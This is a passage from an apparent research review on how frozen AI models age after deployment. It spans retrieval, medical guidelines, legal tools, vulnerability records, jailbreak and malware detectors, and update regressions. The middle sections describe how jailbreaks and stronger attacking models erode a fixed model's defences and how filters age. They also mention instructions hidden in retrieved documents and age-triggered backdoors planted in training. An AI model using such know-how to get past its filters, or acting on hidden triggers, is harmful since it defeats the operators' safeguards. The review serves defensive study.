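A document's freshness score halves every 30 days, while an expired document gets a fixed score of 0.05. On 138 questions about invented policies, the full scoring method reduced outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. But with these default settings, a document that is still valid scores lower than an expired one after about 130 days. That would be a poor rule for statutes, many of which stay in force unchanged for decades. Recording when each document ceased to apply is safer than using its age to guess whether it still does.

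### Reading the evidence

Hu and colleagues tested whether wrong answers came from the search or from the model's use of the results. They first checked whether the search had found all the necessary evidence, then reran the model with only the right documents. If it still failed, they classed the failure as one of interpretation. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back, and if it then failed, they attributed the failure to distraction by those documents.

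Problems after retrieval contributed to 88.9% of GPT-5.4's analysed failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A failure can count as both a search problem and a reading problem, so the percentages for the two add up to more than 100. The samples are small, as the reported percentages and significance tests are consistent with 16 of 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 of 26 for Gemini. Two human reviewers closely agreed with the automatic classification.

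The researchers first set aside cases in which the model was right and the answer key or the grader was wrong. Most errors in the answer key arose because the facts had changed since it was written. A test of current knowledge also goes out of date, so an operator who reuses one for years will start to mark correct answers as mistakes.

To see what distracts a model, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents that always included the right ones.

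| Documents supplied with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the right documents | 70.8% |
| Right documents and outdated ones | 64.6% |
| Right, outdated and off-target documents | 55.6% |
| The same, plus redated and falsified documents | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

An off-target document answers a slightly different question, for example about US sales when the user asked about worldwide sales. Such pages were often newer than the right ones, so a model that relied only on dates would choose them. Outdated documents alone lowered scores by only about six points. A test whose only distractions are outdated documents will therefore make a retrieval system look better than it is.

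The models relied heavily on labels such as dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of genuine and falsified pages lowered it by 23.6 points. An operator who controls the document store can make sure that dates and sources are correct, which is a strong reason to prefer a curated collection to the open web for medical or legal work.

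Asking a model to judge each document before answering also helped in some cases. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% with redated and falsified documents present, but lowered it slightly with only outdated documents.

Old weights are not necessarily the cause of these failures. When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one, and *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that found both tendencies. But TREK's distracting documents contradict one another, and a newer model with the same reasoning ability might fail just as often. Researchers would have to give identical documents to models that differ only in when their training data end to isolate the effect of age.

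### Applying a new guideline

Even with the right evidence and no distractions, a model has to work out what the evidence means for the case at hand. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this step with ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes between successive versions of medical guidelines. They gave 14 models an old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, both with their years, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then graded each answer on three measures:

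- Recognition: the answer reflects the main direction of the change.
- Clinical correctness: the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
- Full incorporation: the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose and which patients qualify.

In an invented example, a 2019 guideline recommends 10 mg of a drug a day for adults over 65, while the 2025 version recommends 5 mg a day for adults over 50 with normal kidney function, and a blood test every year.

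| Model's answer | Recognition | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg for adults over 65 | No | No | No |
| 10 mg for adults over 50 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 mg for adults over 50 with normal kidney function | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with a yearly blood test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer is the most dangerous. It looks current because it has the new age limit, but it doubles the dose and ignores the kidneys. The third is debatable because a grader might consider the blood test too important to leave out.

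GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised 98.0% of the changes, was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and fully incorporated 77.9% of the changes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5% on the same measures. All 14 models recognised far more changes than they fully incorporated. Larger models generally did better, but this gap did not narrow significantly in any comparison within a model family.

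About one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically wrong even though the model had the evidence it needed. This rate indicates the danger better than the 22% of answers that were incomplete, because some omissions do no harm. Two surgeons reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete, and 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect.

The grading has weaknesses. GPT-5 extracted the changes from the guidelines, checked its own extraction in a separate step and then graded the answers. If it misread a guideline in the first two steps, it could mark a correct answer as wrong. It was also somewhat lenient, rating 57.3% of the surgeons' sample as fully incorporated, while the surgeons accepted 52.0%. The surgeons initially disagreed about clinical correctness in 14% of cases, and their specialties were orthopaedics and heart surgery, whereas the guidelines cover much more of medicine.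 A second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Qwen3-4B different scores on the individual measures, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation was almost the same, at 31.4 points against 32.3. However, both graders come from the same company.

ChronoEvo provides only limited evidence about old weights because its prompts included the old recommendation, so a model that repeated it may have copied it from there. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers contained superseded advice, while more than 40% were incomplete, so most of the failures had another cause, such as leaving out a condition. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to prioritise the new evidence, superseded advice fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose to 82.6%, but full incorporation hardly changed.

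Even if a hospital leaves the old guideline out of the prompt, a model may still drop a condition from the new one. Models had more trouble incorporating longer recommendations in full, which suggests showing the doctor the original text of the new recommendation next to the model's summary. The medical search agents that Guan and colleagues tested also brought limited improvement, so a model can give outdated advice even when it finds or is given the current guideline.

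### Tests of legal research tools

Commercial legal research tools combine language models with databases of statutes and cases that vendors keep up to date. Some vendors advertised these tools as free of invented citations. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) tested three of them: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database. The tested tools date from the GPT-4 era, so these figures don't measure the error rates of products on sale in late 2026.

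A later test gave more favourable results. On 16 October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a comparison of four AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, reports that the tools scored higher overall, but the lawyers did better on questions that needed more nuance. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* adds that the tools struggled with questions that span several jurisdictions, where choosing the right source is hardest.

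The two results don't show how much legal tools improved between the tests, because the tests covered different products. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex withdrew before publication. The scoring differed too. Accuracy made up only half of a tool's score in the Vals test, which also rewarded valid sources and clear writing.

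Neither test compares a tool's performance on laws amended in the past few months with its performance on laws that have been stable for years, which would be the most useful comparison for a buyer concerned about ageing. Equal scores would mean that retrieval was making up for the model's old weights. The German test comes closest to this comparison, but it used general models rather than the products that law firms buy.

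### Security records

Security teams need current information about software flaws, but records in the public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), often change after publication, for example when someone discovers that a flaw affects more versions of a program. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* that more than 30,000 of over 200,000 records from the past decade have changed. They tested whether retrieval can give language models the revised version, using serious flaws from earlier years whose records changed in 2024.

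| Method | Model | Answer correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Five models | 0.29–0.36 |
| Plain retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Extra training, no retrieval | Two small models | 0.24–0.26 |
| Extra training and improved retrieval | The same two | 0.83–0.88 |

Plain retrieval didn't help. The retrieved passages contained only about 1% of the information needed for the right answer, because the program compared embeddings, which are very similar for records with neighbouring identifiers. The improved method kept each record as one passage, labelled it with its identifier and gave most weight to exact word matches.

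That last change matters because word-based search counts rare words more heavily. A common formula gives a word that appears in n of N documents a weight of:

ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1]

In a collection of 1,000 records, a word such as "attacker" that appears in 800 of them has a weight of about 0.22. An identifier that appears in only one record has a weight of 6.5, so it counts 29 times as much. The embedding of a whole passage has no comparable mechanism for making one identifier decisive.

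Extra training made the two small models favour revised records over old ones, but without retrieval they still couldn't state what the revised records contained. Once retrieval supplied the right record, extra training added at most 0.05. For this task, improving the search helped far more than changing the weights.

The result supports retrieval only for looking up a known flaw. The questions included the flaw's identifier, which an analyst may not have during an attack. The models in the test are old, and an automatic metric scored the answers. The experiment also doesn't show that a model can recognise an attack. Even after retrieving a threat report that describes a new kind of malicious email in detail, a model may still miss the next such email or follow instructions hidden in it.

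### Facts, skills, perception and refusals

Retrieval can supply a missing fact if the document store contains it and the search finds it. There is strong evidence for this from experiments with German statutes, UK legislation, software manuals and vulnerability records, in which models made large gains when they received the right text. The gains shrink or vanish when the search returns the wrong version.

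Retrieval does not give a model the skill to use what it finds. Given only the right documents, the three models in TREK's controlled test answered between 64% and 71% of the questions correctly. Some of the remaining errors are due to the outdated answer key, but not all. In the test on UK legislation, four models had access to the same kind of stored descriptions of amendments, but their accuracy on questions about changes ranged from 47% to 70%. Stuhlmann and colleagues found that weaker models could not use a long amendment record even when the search had found the right one.

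There is thus good evidence that documents only partly make up for weak reasoning. They can help because a retrieved text may include a worked example or a checklist, and telling the model to judge each document before answering improved some scores without any training. A frozen model keeps its skills as it ages, but it falls behind newer models and may face tasks that its training did not prepare it for.

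For perception, the argument rests on how the systems work rather than on retrieval experiments. A crop classifier has a fixed list of answers. The model in Senegal also had no text input, so no stored report could have helped it name crops missing from its list. A model that accepts both text and images is less limited, because an operator could give it reference photographs of a new weed or vehicle along with the picture to identify. The experiments on text can't show whether this works reliably for subtle differences, in poor light or against camouflage.

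The claim about refusals has the least direct support. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and ignore instructions hidden in documents, and these behaviours are stored in the weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted hidden instructions far better than Haiku 4.5, which suggests that new training can strengthen these behaviours. None of the retrieval experiments measured whether supplying a current list of jailbreaks with each request would give an older model similar protection. Such a list might help against attacks that closely resemble its entries, but it would help less against an attacker who can read the list or keep trying new wordings. Attackers can also hide instructions in any document that the system retrieves.

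## Evidence on attacks that change after deployment

Attackers study the systems they want to defeat, unlike patients, who don't search a hospital's sepsis model for the cases it misses. Frozen weights make this easier because attackers can probe the same model for months, and a weakness they find this year will still be there next year. Once someone publishes the weakness, people who could never have found it themselves can use it. The attackers' tools also improve, as they do in electronic warfare and drone countermeasures, while the model stays the same.

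Ordinary drift can reverse, for example when an epidemic ends. An attacker's best option against a frozen model can't get worse as long as the protection around the model stays the same. Let A(t) be the set of attacks that people know at time t, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. The worst case is then:

worst(t) = max s(a) over all attacks a in A(t)

Each attack's success rate stays the same because the model's weights do, and the set of available attacks, A(t), grows because published attacks seldom disappear. The worst-case success rate can therefore rise or stay level, but not fall. The average success rate, which is all that most studies measure, can rise or fall depending on which attacks people use.

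### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model ignore its safety training. An operator can block such inputs by putting a separate detector in front of the model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how such a detector ages. They arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 in chronological order. They trained the detector, a small language model with 3 billion weights, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged.

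The detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This was mainly due to covariate shift, meaning that the mix of texts changed but whether a given text counted as an attack or a harmless request did not.

Both figures apply when the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless requests. This rate has to be so low because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about as many false alarms as there are attacks. A rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every attack.

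Retraining every week almost eliminated the decline. Piet and colleagues used each week's detector to label the next week's requests, then added those labels to the training data and retrained. They used no human labels after the first month. Over the test period, this version missed 0.3% of attacks, the same as a version that received human labels every week, while the version that was never retrained missed 4.2%.

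The method worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly. Last week's detector still labelled nearly all of this week's requests correctly, so each round of training taught it a small variation on what it had already learned. But any attack the detector misses enters the training data labelled "harmless", and retraining can entrench the mistake. A detector that starts out inaccurate therefore does badly, as the table shows. The figures are the share of attacks missed when 0.3% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm.

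| Retraining | First training on one week of data | First training on one month of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining the detector only on the half of the requests it was least certain about. This worked no better than not retraining it.

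The self-trained detector performed poorly when attacks changed suddenly. It caught only 10% and 14% of successful attempts from two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data. A second method, which checks whether a suspicious request makes a model answer other questions it should refuse, caught 51% and 79%. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new types for human analysts.

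The data are old and less varied than the figure of 3,900 suggests. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 distinct ones, each paired with a different harmful request. The researchers simulated each one's popularity from users' votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, so the rise to 5.5% partly reflects their model of how jailbreaks spread. They considered only single-message attacks written by hand, and they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who could test attempts against it would probably get through more often.

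### The longer record of malware classifiers

Researchers have been testing programs that detect malware, software written to do harm, for much longer than they have been testing jailbreak detectors. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed that much of the apparent early success was not real. They tested two well-known classifiers using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. They report F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

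The classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 when all the years were mixed at random, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years. Malware comes in families of close relatives, and a random split puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, whereas new families keep appearing after deployment. Testing on apps older than the training data gave 0.76 and 0.49, so testing backwards in time makes a model look more durable than it is, as it does with language models.

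Two newer collections extend the record to 2025. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered just over a million Android apps and trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 apps and trained only on those from 2013. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for a gradient-boosting model from each study. The last column shows a different detector, which Kamol and colleagues retrained every month with 400 newly labelled apps.

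| Test period | Malware missed (Haque) | False alarms (Haque) | F1, frozen (Kamol) | F1, retrained monthly (Kamol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to training | 1.7% | 2.7% | 92 | 96 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 40 | 87 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 36 | 71 |

The frozen detector in the study by Haque and colleagues eventually missed most malware, while its false alarms halved. An operator who heard only users' complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving. The averages don't show the large differences between years, and some detectors that Kamol and colleagues tested did better in the later period than in the middle one. F1 also depends on how common malware is in each year's sample, so the share of malware missed is the cleaner measure.

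Monthly retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it. The second edition of *TESSERACT* (2024) likewise found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. The main limit is human labelling. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 a day. At that rate, 400 labels would take a company's whole reviewing capacity for five days, so few companies could produce many times more.

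Attackers did not cause all of this ageing. When Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013, the harmless apps had changed more than the malware, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Ordinary software development can also cause false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a Windows classifier that sent 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools for a closer check, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from its training data. The record shows that security models age, but the archived malware was aimed at earlier detectors, so it is a poor guide to how fast a determined opponent could defeat a new one.

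Losses are often small over shorter periods. Canale also followed a Windows classifier for 14 months. It kept ranking malware above harmless files almost perfectly, but its false-alarm rate drifted, and the share of each month's malware from unfamiliar families rose from 1.3% to 18%. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares new programs with stored examples of known code. Its F1 score fell by 1.7 points over about 18 months, compared with 4.3 points for a conventional classifier. But *DRIFT* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-generated malicious web domains, reports that they miss far more of these domains as the gap between training and test year widens.

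Detectors based on large language models look more durable still, though the tests favour them. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% accuracy on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps, while a system built on language models stayed between about 87% and 92%. The language models were probably trained on text written after 2021, so the test apps may predate their knowledge cutoff, whereas the conventional detector was trained only on older apps. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no steady decline over nine months in a frozen detector based on language models, but all the test malware dated from before the models' release. Neither test shows how well such a detector works on malware written after its knowledge cutoff.

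### Whether newer models resist attack better

The evidence is mixed on whether newer language models resist attacks better than older ones, so operators can't assume that a model's age indicates its risk. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found that attacks succeeded less often against newer releases among 12 Llama and GPT models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that 8.19% of attempts succeeded against the newest of three Claude models, compared with 2.72% and 5.76% for its two predecessors. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models and found no consistent improvement with release date, and some newer versions did worse than older ones.

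The studies disagree even about the Llama family. Huang, Zhang and colleagues saw steady progress, whereas Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that some early Llama models were unusually hard to attack but later releases were not.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide whether an attack has succeeded. *JailMeter* applied eight existing grading methods to the same 330 answers. Depending on the method, the grades matched human judgement between 29% and 81% of the time, and two methods recognised none of the successful attacks. Franco used five language models as judges and counted an attack as successful only if four agreed. Individually, the judges rated between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same attempts as harmful. The newest Claude model also faced a newer attacking model than the other two did, which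 may explain some of its higher rate.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and found that known attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. They may be robust or may have failed to understand the altered requests. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating a difference between two versions of the benchmark as a sign that models have become safer.

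An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will be harder to attack, and has to test the one it would switch to. These comparisons also don't show how much a frozen model has aged. To measure that, someone would have to attack the same model every year with the best attacks of the time and grade the results the same way.

### How a threat model lapses

A threat model is a description of who may attack a system, with what means and for what purpose. Buyers often write one at procurement and choose the system's protections to match. It can become outdated even if the system's weights stay the same, because attackers may gain means that it didn't cover.

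Panfilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that better tools weaken an unchanged target. They used language models to attack other language models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Against a given target, attackers with higher scores on a general knowledge benchmark succeeded more often. The researchers describe the relation with a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

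logit(success rate) = α + β [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)]

Here logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are fitted separately for each target. Suppose that β is 2 and that an attacker that scores 50% on the benchmark succeeds against the target 5% of the time. A new attacker that scores 75% has three times the odds on the benchmark, so its odds of success against the target are 3², or nine, times as high. The success rate rises from 5% to about 32%, although the target has not changed.

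The value of β in this example is only illustrative, and the study compared attackers of different ability at one time rather than following a target for years. Still, stronger attacking models appear regularly, so a frozen model should become easier to attack over time. Early Llama models were unusually robust, which suggests that thorough safety training can lengthen a system's useful life.

A reasonable threat model can soon become too narrow. *JailbreaksOverTime*, published by Piet and colleagues in 2025, left out computer-optimised attacks, partly because they were expensive, required expert knowledge and were less common. Franco's 2026 tests used other kinds of automated attack, which were cheap and needed no human expert. Open models running on the laboratory's own machines drew between 620 and 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from each of the three Claude models. A few months after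 the first round, the attacking model was no longer the strongest available, so the laboratory replaced it for the second. A hospital or defence ministry that had described its likely attackers as "skilled individuals working by hand" would have had to revise that description well before a typical contract ended.

Operators can also invalidate a threat model themselves by connecting an AI model to other software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a jailbreak that makes a simple chatbot produce forbidden text can make a connected model change a file or send a message. If a hospital connects an old chatbot to its appointment system, an attacker could use a weakness that was previously only embarrassing to cancel patients' appointments.

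An attacker may also tamper with a model's training before delivery. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can tell events after their training cutoff from earlier ones, so the attacker could add hidden behaviour that depends on the model's age. However, standard safety training removed such behaviour from the fairly small models they tested.

### Filters around a frozen model

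An outer filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. The operator can update the filter without changing the model's weights. Piet and colleagues argue that this is the main advantage of a separate detector, because a large model's safety training may be months or more behind the latest attacks. Their detector was small enough to train on a single high-end processor.

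A simple formula shows what a filter can achieve. If m is the share of attacks that the filter misses and v the share of those that then succeed against the model, then:

share of attacks that succeed = m × v

Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks and 20% of those succeed against the model, so 1% of all attacks succeed. If attackers improve until 60% of the missed attacks succeed, the overall success rate rises to 3%. Updating the filter so that it misses only 1% of attacks lowers the overall rate to 0.6%, even though attacks that reach the model succeed three times as often as they did at first. If every attack that reaches the model succeeds, the overall rate equals the filter's miss rate, m, and the filter provides all the protection.

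Shen and colleagues found that added defences cut attack success by a third to a half across their 49 models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that most of the known attacks it examined do not defeat the filters now in commercial use, but that the strongest adversaries can still get past them.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider keyword filters fragile, since an attacker can change the wording and keep the meaning. They recommend several layers of protection, including limits on what the model may do without human approval. Such limits do not depend on recognising the attack, so they may hold up better against a new one.

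Canale tested a layered design in a simulation of a large company's computer network. A language model sorted security alerts and dismissed those it judged harmless. Unrestricted models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. In the full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, and the model could dismiss others only under set conditions. This system found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of types that the designers had not used to tune it.

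Outer layers such as filters therefore age too, and an operator who never updates a filter has two frozen models to worry about, the filter and the model it protects. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, found that adapting to drift and resisting deliberate attack are largely separate problems and that both need continual updating. Each update needs its own tests, because a new filter may block harmless requests that the old one let through.

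Filters suit some systems better than others. An online legal assistant can send every question through a filter, which its operator can replace within a day of a new attack. A model on a vehicle or in a remote clinic may have no connection to receive updates. A text filter also does not help an image classifier that fails to recognise a camouflaged vehicle, because the image may contain no sign that the scene was altered.

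## What happens when a deployed model is updated or replaced

An operator can update a filter without changing the model, but a filter can't correct risk estimates that have drifted too high or add a crop to those a classifier can identify. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for adapting a trained model. The main choices for an aged model are to recalibrate its outputs, retrain it on recent data, fine-tune it on a smaller set of new examples or replace it.

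### Recalibrating and retraining

Recalibration leaves the weights alone and corrects the probabilities that the model produces. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent cases with known outcomes:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b ln[p / (1 − p)]

EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating the risk of death from heart surgery, came to predict that 7.6% of patients would die when only 2.8% did. Subtracting 1.05 from the log-odds of each prediction corrects this, turning a prediction of 7.6% into 2.8% and one of 20% into 8%.

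Recalibration fits only two numbers, so a hospital needs far fewer recent cases than it would for retraining. But it keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it can't improve a model's ranking. It can also do harm. If the estimates have become too high for planned operations but are still right for emergencies, a single correction for both groups will make emergency patients look safer than they are.

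Retraining fits the weights again, so a model can learn that fever has become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. The operator has to decide how much old data to keep. Training on the full archive protects against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. But if a guideline has just changed, most of the archive reflects the old guideline. Training only on recent data avoids this, but data from only the summer will include few patients with flu.

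Retraining a model on newer data doesn't always improve it. The Boston radiology model found fewer follow-up recommendations after retraining on newer reports. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that academic medicine has no systematic science to guide retraining.

### Fine-tuning on revised cancer guidelines

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually on a small set of examples. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to teach current US cancer guidelines to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They asked the model whether it agreed with each current recommendation and wrote training questions about those it rejected.

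The model was then tested on 1,992 real cases of 16 types of cancer. It had to determine each cancer's stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread and affects the choice of treatment. A separate test of conversations with clinicians measured whether the model had kept its broader medical abilities.

| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | Broader medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
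| Unchanged model | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning with matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning with short-answer questions | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Model editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Model editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

A matching question presents several patients with one shared list of answers, so the model has to tell similar recommendations apart. This format worked best, and a second open model, Llama 3.1 8B, also improved by 7.2 points. Model editing is meant to change individual facts without affecting others, but both editing methods cut the broader score by more than half. Retrieval also lowered that score, though an operator can switch it off for questions outside oncology.

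The fine-tuned model still got more than a third of the stages wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% without this training, so replacing a small model may achieve as much as fine-tuning it. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning removes outdated knowledge, because the model may have rejected a recommendation without ever having learned an earlier version. The researchers work for Xunfei Healthcare, a health-technology company.

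Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the new test's lung-cancer cases from 44.8% to 58.4%. On an older test's lung-cancer questions, the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% because most of the answer key was out of date. The older test alone would have made the update look harmful, so operators who check an update against old questions have to update the answers first.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

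A regression is a case or ability that a model handled correctly before an update but gets wrong after it. Suppose a clinic compares two models on the same 1,000 cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Suppose a clinic replaces its AI model and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the new model fails on 60 cases that the old one got right. If most of those cases concern children's doses, the update has made the clinic more dangerous for children. Staff may also have learned where the old model was unreliable and won't expect errors in new places.

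Researchers call these 60 cases, which the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all 1,000 cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the 800 cases that the old model got right, which gives 7.5%. A buyer who compares two published rates has to check how each was calculated.

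Sheng and Lu describe a school arithmetic problem that Qwen2.5 solved but its successor, Qwen3, did not when its reasoning mode was switched off. A teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The teacher therefore earns $7,425 a week. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, as if the teacher gave only five classes from Monday to Friday.

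The rate of regression depends on the task and the instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With a simple prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements. A more complex prompt with a marking scheme produced much higher regression rates for nearly all the model families tested. Reverting from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 also caused regressions, losing 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

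An operator could keep both models and send the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify those cases, such as the new model's confidence or how far the two models' probabilities differ. No signal worked best for every task and every update. Some negative flips were cases that had not been difficult for the old model, so a list of known difficult cases would miss them.

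Replacing the search program, or retriever, can also cause regressions. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies queries that worked before the retriever was replaced and failed afterwards, even though the language model stayed the same.

### Tests that an update has to pass

A regression test runs a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and compares the results case by case. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that operators group the cases by risk and set a minimum score for each group. An update that falls below any minimum is held for review, even if its average score is high. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and have no security violations.

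One trial tested seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Database and login code stayed stable, but output in JSON, a format that other programs read, often changed. Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its results in an extra layer of data. A person could still read the answer, but software that expected the old layout might reject it. The trial was small and manual, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model has changed.

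A small test that finds no regressions offers limited reassurance. If an operator checks n randomly chosen cases and finds none, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that is 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. For rare but dangerous situations, such as an overdose, testers have to choose cases deliberately because a random sample will contain too few.

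Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that editing a prompt can also change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. The operator therefore has to rerun the tests after editing a prompt, just as after changing the model, the search program or the documents.

### Limits on how much an update can change

Developers can also discourage regressions during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach that minimises the new model's error while keeping its negative flip rate below a set limit. In practice, developers replace the limit with a penalty that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer flips in image classifiers, with the same or better accuracy. It notes that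 flips are most likely when developers add new classes, which the crop classifier in Senegal would have needed.

A penalty reduces regressions but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a safe range for every weight before the update. Their program searches for the widest ranges that keep accuracy on test cases from the old task above a chosen minimum. To check this, it calculates the worst outputs that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce. If the safe range for a weight is 0.46 to 0.53 and new training moves it to 0.60, the program sets it back to 0.53. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses.

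The guarantee has to allow for chance in the choice of test cases. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √[ln(20) / 2,000], or 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case accuracy of 95% on the test cases supports a guarantee of only 91.1%. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so the model's answers on individual cases can still change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for text classifiers that detect hate speech or judge reviews. In deeper networks, the calculated worst case becomes too pessimistic, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. The method preserves performance on old data with old labels, so when a law or guideline has reversed the right answer, the operator first has to remove the affected cases from the test, or the guarantee will protect the outdated answers.

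### When a model learns from its own alerts

Treatment that prevents a predicted outcome makes a good model look worse, and retraining on the resulting records turns this measurement problem into a fault in the model itself:

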